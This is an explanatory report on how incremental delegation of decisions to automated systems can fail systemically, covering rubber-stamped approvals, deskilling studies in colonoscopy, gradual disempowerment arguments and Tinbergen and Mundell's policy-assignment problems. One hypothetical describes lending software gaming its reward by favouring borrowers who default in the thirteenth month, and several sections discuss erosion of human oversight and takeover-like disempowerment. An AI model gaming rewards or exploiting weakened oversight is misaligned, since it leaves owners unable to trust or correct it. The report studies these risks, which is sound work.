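# Systemic failure from incremental delegation of decisions to automated systems

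## What delegation is, and how a whole can fail when its parts work

Firms and governments let automated systems make many decisions that people used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, how much electricity a building draws, and which job applicants get an interview. They usually hand over these decisions one at a time and judge each handover separately. Systemic failure from incremental delegation occurs when every handover looks sensible but the arrangement as a whole still breaks down, sometimes without any machine being defective. Ideas that help explain it come from economics, the study of industrial accidents and, more recently, AI safety research.

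The person who must approve the next handover typically compares the automated system with the staff who do the job now, assuming that everything else stays the same. If the system makes fewer mistakes, that is a good reason to adopt it. But it may also change the conditions under which other systems, already run by the organisation and its neighbours, passed their own tests. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, an eleventh adds ten more, and twenty form 190. These figures are upper limits, since most pairs will never affect each other, but testing the eleventh system alone examines none of its pairings. Such a test therefore cannot show whether the whole is still safe once that system is in place.

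### Degrees of delegation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. Delegation, a narrower term, means giving an automated system the power to make, or effectively settle, a decision that people used to make. That power comes in degrees, as a bank's handling of a loan application can illustrate.

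| Degree | What happens to the application |
| --- | --- |
| The system advises | The software produces a credit score and a recommendation. A loan officer reads the file and decides. |
| The system acts after approval | The software prepares the decision and the contract. Nothing goes out until an officer approves it. |
| The system acts unless stopped | The software grants the loan and pays out at the end of the day. An officer can block the payment before then. |
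| The system acts alone | The software grants or refuses the loan at once. Staff see monthly totals. |

Scales of this sort go back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or running code. The levels are named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses the same five levels and attaches stricter controls to the higher ones.

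Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A bank can buy the most capable lending software on the market and still require an officer's approval for every loan. So the software's capability alone doesn't determine which row of the table the bank should choose.

A system's official row can also differ from its real one. An officer who must clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The system then makes the decisions in practice, although officially it acts after approval. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver level, and note that an agent which needs one simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as an agent which needs none. Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so a second program could approve an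 application without any person reviewing it.

A full handover involves more than the power to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, along with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and a way to establish trust. This describes delegation done well. Authority can easily be transferred without the rest, leaving the loan officer to answer for decisions they no longer really make.

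Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. A change in either can invalidate the certificate. Read strictly, this means that every new delegation requires a review of the certificates of older systems whose environment it changes. The logic seems right, and it matters for the safety of the whole, though few organisations would welcome the paperwork.

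### Goals, couplings and loops

A goal is an outcome that policymakers or an organisation want to hold at a chosen level, such as employment, the price of electricity or, for a bank, the share of loans that go bad. An instrument is something a decision-maker can set to reach a goal, such as a subsidy, a limit on power use or the minimum credit score for a mortgage. People often delegate control of the instrument to an automated system but still choose the goal themselves.

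A coupling is a link through which one system's action changes what another system observes or can do, even if no cable or contract connects them. Suppose several banks in a town let software decide on mortgages, and each program lends less when local house prices fall, because a cheaper house is weaker security for the loan. One bank's refusals reduce the number of buyers, and prices fall. The other banks' programs then lend less too, prices fall further, and the first bank's program responds to a fall it helped cause. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects through which a system's action influences its own next action. Some loops die out after a round or two and others grow, depending on how strongly each step responds to the one before.

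If a builder in the town cannot sell any houses and goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy may ruin a supplier, whose unpaid debts then weaken a bank. This is a cascade, in which one failure or withdrawal triggers the next. Meanwhile, homeowners who never applied for a loan lose money as their houses fall in value. Their loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decision-maker therefore ignores.

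### Three kinds of failure

When automated lending goes wrong, the remedy depends on which of these has happened:

- A faulty system does not do what its specification says. The software reads monthly income as annual income and refuses people who qualify.
- A misaligned system pursues something other than what its owner or user wants. The bank rewards the software for loans that survive their first year, and the software learns to favour borrowers who default in the thirteenth month.
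- An interaction failure is a harmful outcome that arises from how systems act on one another, and that repairing any one of them would not have prevented. Each mortgage program in the town follows a prudent rule, and together they push prices down.

"Repairing" here means only bringing a system back to its specification or to what its owner wants. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows why this narrow definition is needed. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how the landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The onboard software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate touchdown, so the software treated them as touchdown and shut down the engines. The spacecraft fell to the surface, even though the legs, software and engines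 had all met their requirements.

The software did what its specification required, so the small change that would have saved the mission would have been a redesign rather than the repair of a fault. The missing knowledge was about how the legs and the software worked together, which no single component's specification covered. Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of a system, that reliability is a property of its parts, and that neither guarantees the other. They cite, for example, nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design, whose calculated mean time between failures is 10,000 years.

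The lander had one customer and one mission, so somebody could in principle have checked every interaction. The ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium is closer to incremental delegation. According to an analysis by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, which Leveson and colleagues reproduce, separate groups made decisions about the design of the vessel and the harbour, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the running of the ship. Each decision could be correct within its narrow context, but none of the groups knew how its choices might combine with the others'.

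*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws a similar boundary, dividing AI risks by cause into misuse, where people intend the harm, misalignment, and systemic risks, which do not require any single AI system to behave badly. Its systemic category is wider than interaction failure because it includes slow social changes such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Grey and Segerie warn that most real cases will mix several causes. *Systemic Risks*, from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), where Grey and Segerie also work, compares such risks to the 2008 financial crisis, which arose from the combined choices of many institutions. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because plenty of the lending before 2008 was bad in itself. Researchers disagree about whether systems that all truly do what their owners want could still fail together.

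### Kahn's small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn's 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" describes how reasonable choices can add up to a bad result. Its example is a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, where Kahn taught at Cornell University. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they were the only transport that ran reliably in all weathers. In good conditions people took the car, the bus or the plane, and they used the train only when conditions were bad. Fares no longer covered the cost of the service, and according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the line closed in May 1959, which dismayed people who had usually travelled by other means.

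The problem arises because the travellers' choices were much smaller than the railway's. Travellers decided about one trip at a time, and no single trip could affect the railway's survival, so it would have been irrational to consider it. The railway had to decide whether to keep the line or close it, and had only the sum of those trips to go by. Suppose that 20,000 residents would each have paid $15 a year, or $300,000 in total, just to know that the train would be there in a snowstorm. If the line was losing $200,000 a year, closing it left the town $100,000 a year worse off. But residents could only buy tickets and had no way to pay for keeping the line open. In Kahn's words, consumers can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

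Those numbers are invented, and Kahn's evidence was thin. He proposed asking residents how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service, and comparing the answer with what they actually spent. He expected the pledges to be higher, but only on the basis of introspection. Even if they were higher, the pledges would justify keeping the line only if they covered its loss. So the case shows that small choices can destroy something people value more than it costs, but not whether that happened in Ithaca. Later examples rest on firmer facts. The ecologist William Odum pointed out in 1982 that Connecticut and Massachusetts had lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970, through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts, without anyone deciding to destroy the marshes.

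Kahn also noticed that choosing one option is a small vote for removing the other. Travellers who took the car assumed that the train would still run tomorrow. A department that delegates its routine decisions may make the same assumption about its fallback, meaning the people, procedures or equipment that can take over when the automated system stops. For example, a bank department may assume that experienced loan officers will still be there for the hard cases. If every department reasons this way, the bank stops training loan officers.

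The parallel is limited because Ithaca's travellers had no way to decide together, whereas a single firm's managers could assess the combined effect of its delegations if they chose to. Within a firm, then, the tyranny of small decisions is mostly due to neglect, and managers can correct it. Nobody has the job of doing this across firms unless a regulator takes it on.

### Perrow's normal accidents, and the reply

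Kahn's argument explains how an organisation can drift into an arrangement that nobody chose, but not why that arrangement might then fail suddenly. The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), whose theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He singled out two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. A system that is only complex, such as a university, produces surprises, but people have time to work them out. In a system that is only tightly coupled, trouble spreads fast, but along routes that engineers can foresee and block.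 Where a system has both properties, Perrow argued, small local failures will sometimes combine and spread before anyone understands them. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system's design, however rare they are.

Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup O-ring seal, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second, and confidence in the backup had contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. A bank that installs a second program to check the first runs a similar risk if both learned from the same data.

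Some researchers replied by pointing to organisations that ought to have had accidents but mostly did not. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts conceded that the idea of normal accidents was well grounded in experience and theory, but described three exceptions: the managers of a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers in this tradition attribute this safety to habits such as a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify, and deference to the people who know the work. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing.

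Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides, and their criticism is more useful than either position. Perrow ranked whole industries by complexity and coupling, but his ranking fits the accident record poorly. Commercial aviation should be dangerous according to the ranking but has very few accidents, while mining, which he placed fairly low, has a long history of them. Perrow admitted in a footnote that some of the rankings might have been inferred from the accident rates they were supposed to explain. Leveson and colleagues also argue that most of the reliable organisations were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The reliable organisations also had nearly complete technical knowledge, stable procedures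 and a mission that put safety first or close to it.

A company that adds a new automated system every few months has none of those advantages, so the reliability research is less reassuring in its case. But coupling is largely a design choice, and a company can loosen it by accepting some loss of efficiency. Slack costs money, and firms often delegate in order to remove it.

The sailor's power to abort works because a carrier usually operates in nearly empty airspace, where breaking off a landing is almost always safe. At busy airports, pilots who correctly broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A stop button protects people only where stopping is safe, and stopping was not safe when data centres in Virginia disconnected from the electricity grid at the same time in July 2024.

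### An order of work

Anyone judging a set of delegations can work through six steps, each of which supplies what the next one needs. The first is to list what automated systems decide in practice, including decisions that people only nominally approve. The second is to test whether the organisation can reach all of its goals at once, because engineering can't reconcile goals that conflict. The third is to trace the couplings between the systems, including those that run through prices or other firms. The fourth is to estimate the size of the effects, including those on electricity, jobs and wages, since many real couplings are too weak to matter. It makes sense to choose safeguards, or to decline the next delegation, only after these four steps. The last step is to investigate failures when they occur, using the earlier findings, because investigators who start from the damage alone tend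 to look for a broken part when there may not be one.

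## Listing what has been delegated, and why the share keeps growing

An inventory of delegations needs one row for each decision rather than one for each piece of software. A bank whose list just says "credit platform" may discover, once it lists decisions, that the platform grants mortgages, sets overdraft limits and chooses which late payers get a phone call, although managers remember delegating only the mortgage decisions. The people who work with a system every day should help fill in the rows, because they know which human approvals are a formality.

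For each decision, the inventory records who may override the system, how often anyone does, how fast the system acts, what data it uses, and whether people could still do the job without it. Speed matters because a faster system can do more damage before anyone steps in. If a fault takes an hour to notice, a fraud filter that screens 50 card payments a second will have screened 180,000 by then. The data matters because two systems that react to the same house-price index may be coupled. The entry on whether people could still do the job should include figures, such as the share of the workload they could handle and the date they last tried.

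### Permission to override, and its use

Formal authority is easy to look up but a poor measure of who decides in practice. A board that has dropped its regular check-ins with an automated chief executive still has the formal authority to dismiss it. The override record is a better measure because it shows how often people reject, change or stop what the system does.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the difference between formal and actual control. When the agent asks for permission before it runs a command, the user formally controls that step. Yet users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic took this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, and on several of its plans it switched the default to a mode that lets the agent work longer without asking.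 Anthropic has a commercial interest in more autonomous agents, but the software developer Simon Willison also thinks that "confirmation fatigue is real", and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make anyone safer.

A low override rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. To interpret it, an organisation also needs to know how often the system is wrong. Suppose that loan officers reverse 0.3% of the software's decisions, and that colleagues who reread a random sample of files, without seeing the software's answer, judge 2% of its decisions to be wrong. Even if every reversal was justified, the officers caught at most 15% of the errors (0.3/2). If the error rate had been 0.3%, they might have caught all of them.

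The record also has to cover every kind of intervention, because a log of approvals alone would miss changes in how people supervise. As Claude Code users gain experience, the share of sessions in which they approve everything automatically rises from 20% to over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's research. But they also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong, which may well be a better use of their attention.

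Here is part of an inventory for an imaginary bank.

| Decision | Who may override | How often anyone does | How fast the system acts | What it observes | Could people still do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant a mortgage | Loan officer, before the contract goes out | 3 in 1,000 | Within a minute, then waits for approval | Income, credit history, local house prices | Yes, for a tenth of applications |
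| Block a card payment | Fraud desk, after the block | 1 in 200 blocks | Under a second | Spending pattern, location, a fraud list shared with other banks | No, there are too many payments |
| Reject a job applicant | Recruiter, at any time | Never in the past year | Overnight | CV and test score | Partly: two of nine recruiters remain |
| Switch the data centre to backup power | Site engineer, after the switch | Once in the past year | A fraction of a second | Voltage of the public grid | Yes, but slowly; last drill 14 months ago |

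The screening software acts alone in practice, and the bank should classify it that way, even though the recruiter formally has more freedom to intervene than anyone else in the table. The site engineer's record looks similar, but only because nobody can overrule a decision made in a fraction of a second. An auditor reviewing that decision would look at who chose the voltage that triggers the switch.

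### How much work has changed hands

Some of the clearest figures on delegated work come from programming. Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's products rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by the second quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The 90% in the title is the leadership's estimate for all code, including scripts and experiments. Anthropic later reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude's share of code contributions in September was over 90%.

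The trend is also visible outside AI companies, which are bound to adopt their own products early. Anthropic reports in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where most of the world's software is developed, has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code alone makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to a project's code) a week, or 4.5% of the total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

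These figures measure work rather than decisions. An engineer who reads every line before accepting it has delegated the writing but still decides what goes into the product. But Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If they spent the same hours on review, each line would get about an eighth of the attention. The Next Web describes human code review as the new constraint inside the company. This creates pressure to review less or to let another program do the reviewing, and either choice would delegate the decision as well as the work.

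### What pushes the share upward

Competition on speed and cost usually starts the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms that insist on close human oversight will lose ground to firms that don't. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay social contributions and follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, but they face few equivalent costs for software. There is some evidence that delegating more raises output. Anthropic reports that among business customers, users of Claude Code's automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes, though some of that gap may exist because the keenest programmers adopted the mode first.

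As automated systems become more reliable, careful checking becomes harder to justify financially. Suppose a bank spends $6 to have an officer check a file, and a wrong decision costs it $2,000 on average. If the software errs in 5% of cases, the bank spends $120 for each error it finds. At an error rate of 0.1%, it spends $6,000 to avoid a $2,000 loss. The break-even point is 0.3%, and below it a sensible manager stops the checks. The calculation is correct for the costs it includes, but it leaves out harm to people outside the bank and the practice that officers get from checking. It also treats errors as independent, when a faulty update could cause errors in thousands of files on the same morning.

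*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this problem. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Firms that deploy unverified systems bear only part of the risk, so deployment can be rational for each firm but bad for all of them together. The model also explains why chatbots and short pieces of code spread first, since a person can verify their output in seconds. This suggests that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the share of decisions it makes in other fields, such as medicine.

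Deference, like cost, increases the share of decisions left to automated systems. People who check a system that is nearly always right find almost no errors, and their attention drifts. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In another experiment, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when software was also looking for growths. An organisation can therefore keep paying for checks that become less effective each year.

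Finally, people lose skills, or never acquire them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can begin before any machine takes over, because neither firms nor students want to invest in abilities they expect software to replace. Catalini and colleagues add that experts develop their judgement by doing routine work when they are young. A law firm that automates this work saves money now, but in fifteen years it will have fewer people who can check the software. Senior staff may speed this up by turning what they know into training data. Each loss of skill makes people look worse the next time they are compared with software, so the share of delegated decisions rises again.

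### The colonoscopy study and its rivals

Direct evidence for the last of these steps is limited, at least in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill after exposure to AI in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

The study measured how often doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen and, as part of a trial, switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without its help. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.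 They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

A drop this large within three months would be alarming, but there are several reasons for caution. The study compares two periods, and the software was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates were partly luck. The five female doctors'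 detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which by a rough weighting accounts for two-thirds of the overall drop, while the change among the 14 men was small enough that it could have been chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which matters most for cancer, did not change.

If the effect is real, lack of practice is unlikely to explain it, because the doctors still worked without the software in 47% of the later cases. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular help makes people less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

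A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after, with no significant change. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. It was 36.3% after the removal, which did not differ from the original share after adjustment for patients' characteristics. The software helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but seems to have had no lasting effect on either group.

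The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their evidence is limited, since three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase of the trial. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, though doctors may improve over that period anyway. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result "a reassuring signal". A temporary dip in performance seems plausible, but a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors remains unproven. None of these studies can show what happens when people never learn the skill at all, which is probably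 the larger danger.

The Polish figures also show why an inventory should record how well people did a job before it was delegated, since nobody can measure that afterwards. Without that baseline, a delegation can look more beneficial than it is. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with its help and 22.4% without it. A manager who compared only the last two figures would conclude that the software adds almost three percentage points, and might extend its use to every day of the week. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance, so the study does not show that the software made care worse.

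### When institutions need people less

Inside a single firm, these drivers mostly threaten the quality of decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that across a whole society they could weaken the main reason institutions serve people. Citizens influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions need their work and consent. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

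Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, mainly with money they earn by working. If AI does the work instead, consumers no longer get that money, and firms have less reason to make what they want. People might still live well on investments or state payments while their influence over the economy shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

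The same argument applies to the state. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them reasons to educate their populations and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money instead of taxing their citizens, tend to be less responsive to those citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police and administration would be in a similar position. State payments are the obvious remedy for lost wages, but they would make people depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or work.

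Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen while each AI system follows the goals it was given. In this report's terms, that would be an interaction failure on the largest possible scale. They describe a chain of plausible mechanisms but give no probability or timetable, and some links are weaker than others. Norway, for example, has a large oil income and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them.

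In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the people in them slide towards catastrophe without organising against it. Real technological upheavals have provoked resistance, from the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also doubts that the technology would spread evenly enough to make disempowerment "global and permanent", given how differently the European Union, China and the United States regulate it. On this view, the path could branch, reverse or end in open conflict. It is fair to criticise the scenarios for running too smoothly, but the criticism is less reassuring than it first seems. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites' revolt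 was short-lived. Strikers also rely on someone needing their work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions serve people fairly well, which is also open to dispute. When the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002, they found that majorities who disagreed with economic elites or organised interests generally lost. The share of US adults in the lowest bands of an international literacy test rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. If institutions already respond badly and many people already struggle to follow a written argument, delegation did not cause the problem, but society is also less able to notice and correct a bad delegation than the argument implies. Likewise, a single organisation's "human fallback" may have been weak long before it adopted any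 software.

### A simulation of fading capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, turns part of this argument into a mathematical model. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slow, structural problems. In the model, crises make human deliberation look too slow, so institutions delegate more. Their own ability to judge then declines, and this leads them to delegate still more. The central equation is

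C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

where C is the human capacity to contest and change the machines' recommendations, and D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. U equals 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With complete delegation and no use, capacity shrinks by 17% a year and halves in less than four years.

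In the simulation, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall below the level from which institutions could realistically recover. It takes 40 to 50 years with slower erosion (3% and 2%) and 8 to 12 with faster erosion (15% for both). Sahoo regards the conclusion as robust because capacity crosses the threshold in every case, but this follows from the form of the equation. The expression in brackets never exceeds 1, so capacity can stay level or fall but never grow, whatever the values of δ and α. People in the model cannot retrain, hire or learn from a failure. Any model of this kind will reach any threshold above zero if enough delegation continues for long enough. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms. The published equation cannot produce a recovery, so the simulation must include something the equation omits.

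The supporting data are also weak. Sahoo takes the erosion rates from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and fading individual skills, which are at best loosely related to a government delegating to AI. As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Sahoo acknowledges that the model is deterministic, that the check covers one country and that the parameters are very uncertain. The timings are best read as consequences of the assumed rates, not as a forecast.

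### Whether people can take a decision back

Any argument that delegation causes a permanent loss of human control must address whether people could recover it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three steps that writers often run together: the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of people's ability to act, and the loss of any realistic way to restore it. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation establishes only the transfer, because people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

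For the imaginary bank, these practical matters belong in the last column of the inventory. The bank can replace the mortgage software if the contract lets it leave, another supplier exists, and enough officers have recently decided a batch of applications well without the software's help. Recruitment is harder to take back, since seven of the nine recruiters have gone and their successors would need time to learn the work. The fraud filter is the hardest to replace. No number of clerks could judge 50 payments a second, so the bank would need another automated system, preferably one that did not learn from the same shared fraud list.

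## Testing whether the goals can all be met at once

An inventory shows which system makes each decision. To find out whether those decisions are compatible, an organisation needs to add to each row the goal that the decision serves and the other goals it affects. For example, a limit on factories' power use may be meant to control the price of electricity, but it also affects jobs. Fairly simple mathematics can then show whether any combination of settings would meet all the goals, and whether systems that each serve one goal would ever reach that combination.

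### Tinbergen's counting rule

*Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (Tinbergen, 1952) takes a government's desired results as given and solves for the policies, whereas economists usually take the policies as given and calculate the results. Each goal supplies an equation and each policy instrument an unknown, so to reach several independent goals exactly, a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments. If it has too few, its policy is, in Tinbergen's words, "inconsistent or contradictory". If it has more than it needs, several combinations will work, and it can specify what it wants more exactly.

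Two instruments count as one if they move all the goals in the same proportions. For instance, interest rates and public spending both work mainly through total demand, so a government can't easily use one to create jobs and the other to hold down prices. An instrument also stops counting once it reaches a limit, as a subsidy does when it falls to zero and can't be cut further.

Tinbergen later ranked policies by their number of aims, from complete laissez-faire, which has none, to a fully regulated war economy. An organisation moves up this scale each time it adopts a system with its own goal, but it does not always gain a new instrument.

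Suppose that the price of electricity is 1 unit too high and employment is 1 unit too low, and that the government's only instrument raises or lowers both equally. If it lowers both by half a unit, the price error falls to 0.5 but the employment error grows to 1.5. The sum of the squared errors, a common measure of total error, rises from 2 to 2.5. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) works through a case like this and shows that the best action is to do nothing.

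Counting instruments across a whole government can also mislead when separate bodies control them. Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett (2005), in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*, consider a decision-maker with enough instruments to reach all its own targets. Unless all the decision-makers agree on what to aim for, either the others have no influence over the targets they share with it, or no equilibrium exists, meaning that somebody always has a reason to change course. A second agency with its own subsidy may therefore add an instrument without adding any control.

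### Mundell's assignment problem

With enough instruments, a solution exists, but separate decision-makers may still move away from it. In *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, Mundell (1962) considered a country with a fixed exchange rate whose goals are full employment without inflation and equal flows of money into and out of the country. Its instruments are the interest rate and the government's budget.

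Suppose the country has full employment but more money flows out than in, and the finance ministry is responsible for closing this gap. It raises taxes. People spend less, including on imports, and the gap closes, but workers lose their jobs. The central bank, which is responsible for employment, cuts the interest rate until spending recovers. Imports return to their earlier level, but the lower interest rate leads investors to move money abroad, so the gap is wider than before. The ministry raises taxes again, and taxes and the interest rate both move further from the levels that would meet both goals.

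With the jobs swapped, the central bank raises the interest rate to attract money from abroad and close the gap, and the ministry cuts taxes to restore employment. Imports return to their old level, but the higher interest rate still attracts money, so the remaining gap is smaller than the original. After a few more rounds, the country is close to both goals.

Mundell concluded that governments should pair each policy with the objective on which it has the most influence. Influence here is relative, measured by the ratio of a policy's effect on one goal to its effect on the other. Mundell called this principle a "necessary companion" to Tinbergen's rule, which concerns only whether a solution exists and where it lies. Mundell's principle requires less knowledge than a full solution does. Enders and Lapan describe his basic problem as how to reach both goals when nobody knows the economy's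 underlying parameters. Which policy goes with which goal depends on Mundell's assumptions, above all that investors respond to interest rates, and he admitted an exception that was "remote in practice but possible in theory".

### Two systems that work alone and fail together

Automated systems can repeat this mistake much faster. In an invented example, a government delegates control of electricity prices to System A, which sets a power allowance for factories. It delegates employment to System B, which sets a subsidy for employers who hire. A larger allowance lets factories run more shifts, but it also raises demand for electricity and therefore its price. A larger subsidy creates jobs, many of them in shops and offices, which also use electricity but aren't covered by the allowance. This matrix gives the size of each effect.

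| Effect on | One more unit of allowance | One more unit of subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity price | +1 | +1.2 |
| Employment | +1.2 | +1 |

In every round, each system changes its instrument by half a unit for each unit of error in its own goal. Running alone, either system halves its error every round, so both would pass a separate test. Now suppose that they run together, starting with the price 1 too high and employment 1 too low. System A cuts the allowance by 0.5 and System B raises the subsidy by 0.5:

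Price error: 1 − (1 × 0.5) + (1.2 × 0.5) = 1.1

Employment error: −1 − (1.2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −1.1

Each system moves its own result closer to its goal, but the other system moves it back by slightly more, so both errors grow by 10% in every round.

Mundell's rule suggests swapping the two systems' instruments, since the allowance affects employment more than it affects the price, and the subsidy affects the price more than it affects employment. System A now sets the subsidy and System B sets the allowance, each again changing its instrument by half a unit for each unit of error. The price error becomes 1 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, the employment error becomes −0.9, and both shrink by 10% a round.

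| Round | Size of both errors, original pairing | Size of both errors, swapped pairing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.35 |

Solving the two equations together shows that raising the allowance by 5 units and cutting the subsidy by 5 meets both goals. The price changes by 5 − 6 = −1 and employment by 6 − 5 = +1. The separate systems move the allowance and subsidy in the opposite directions. After eight rounds of the original pairing, System A has cut the allowance by 5.7 units, when it should have raised it by 5.

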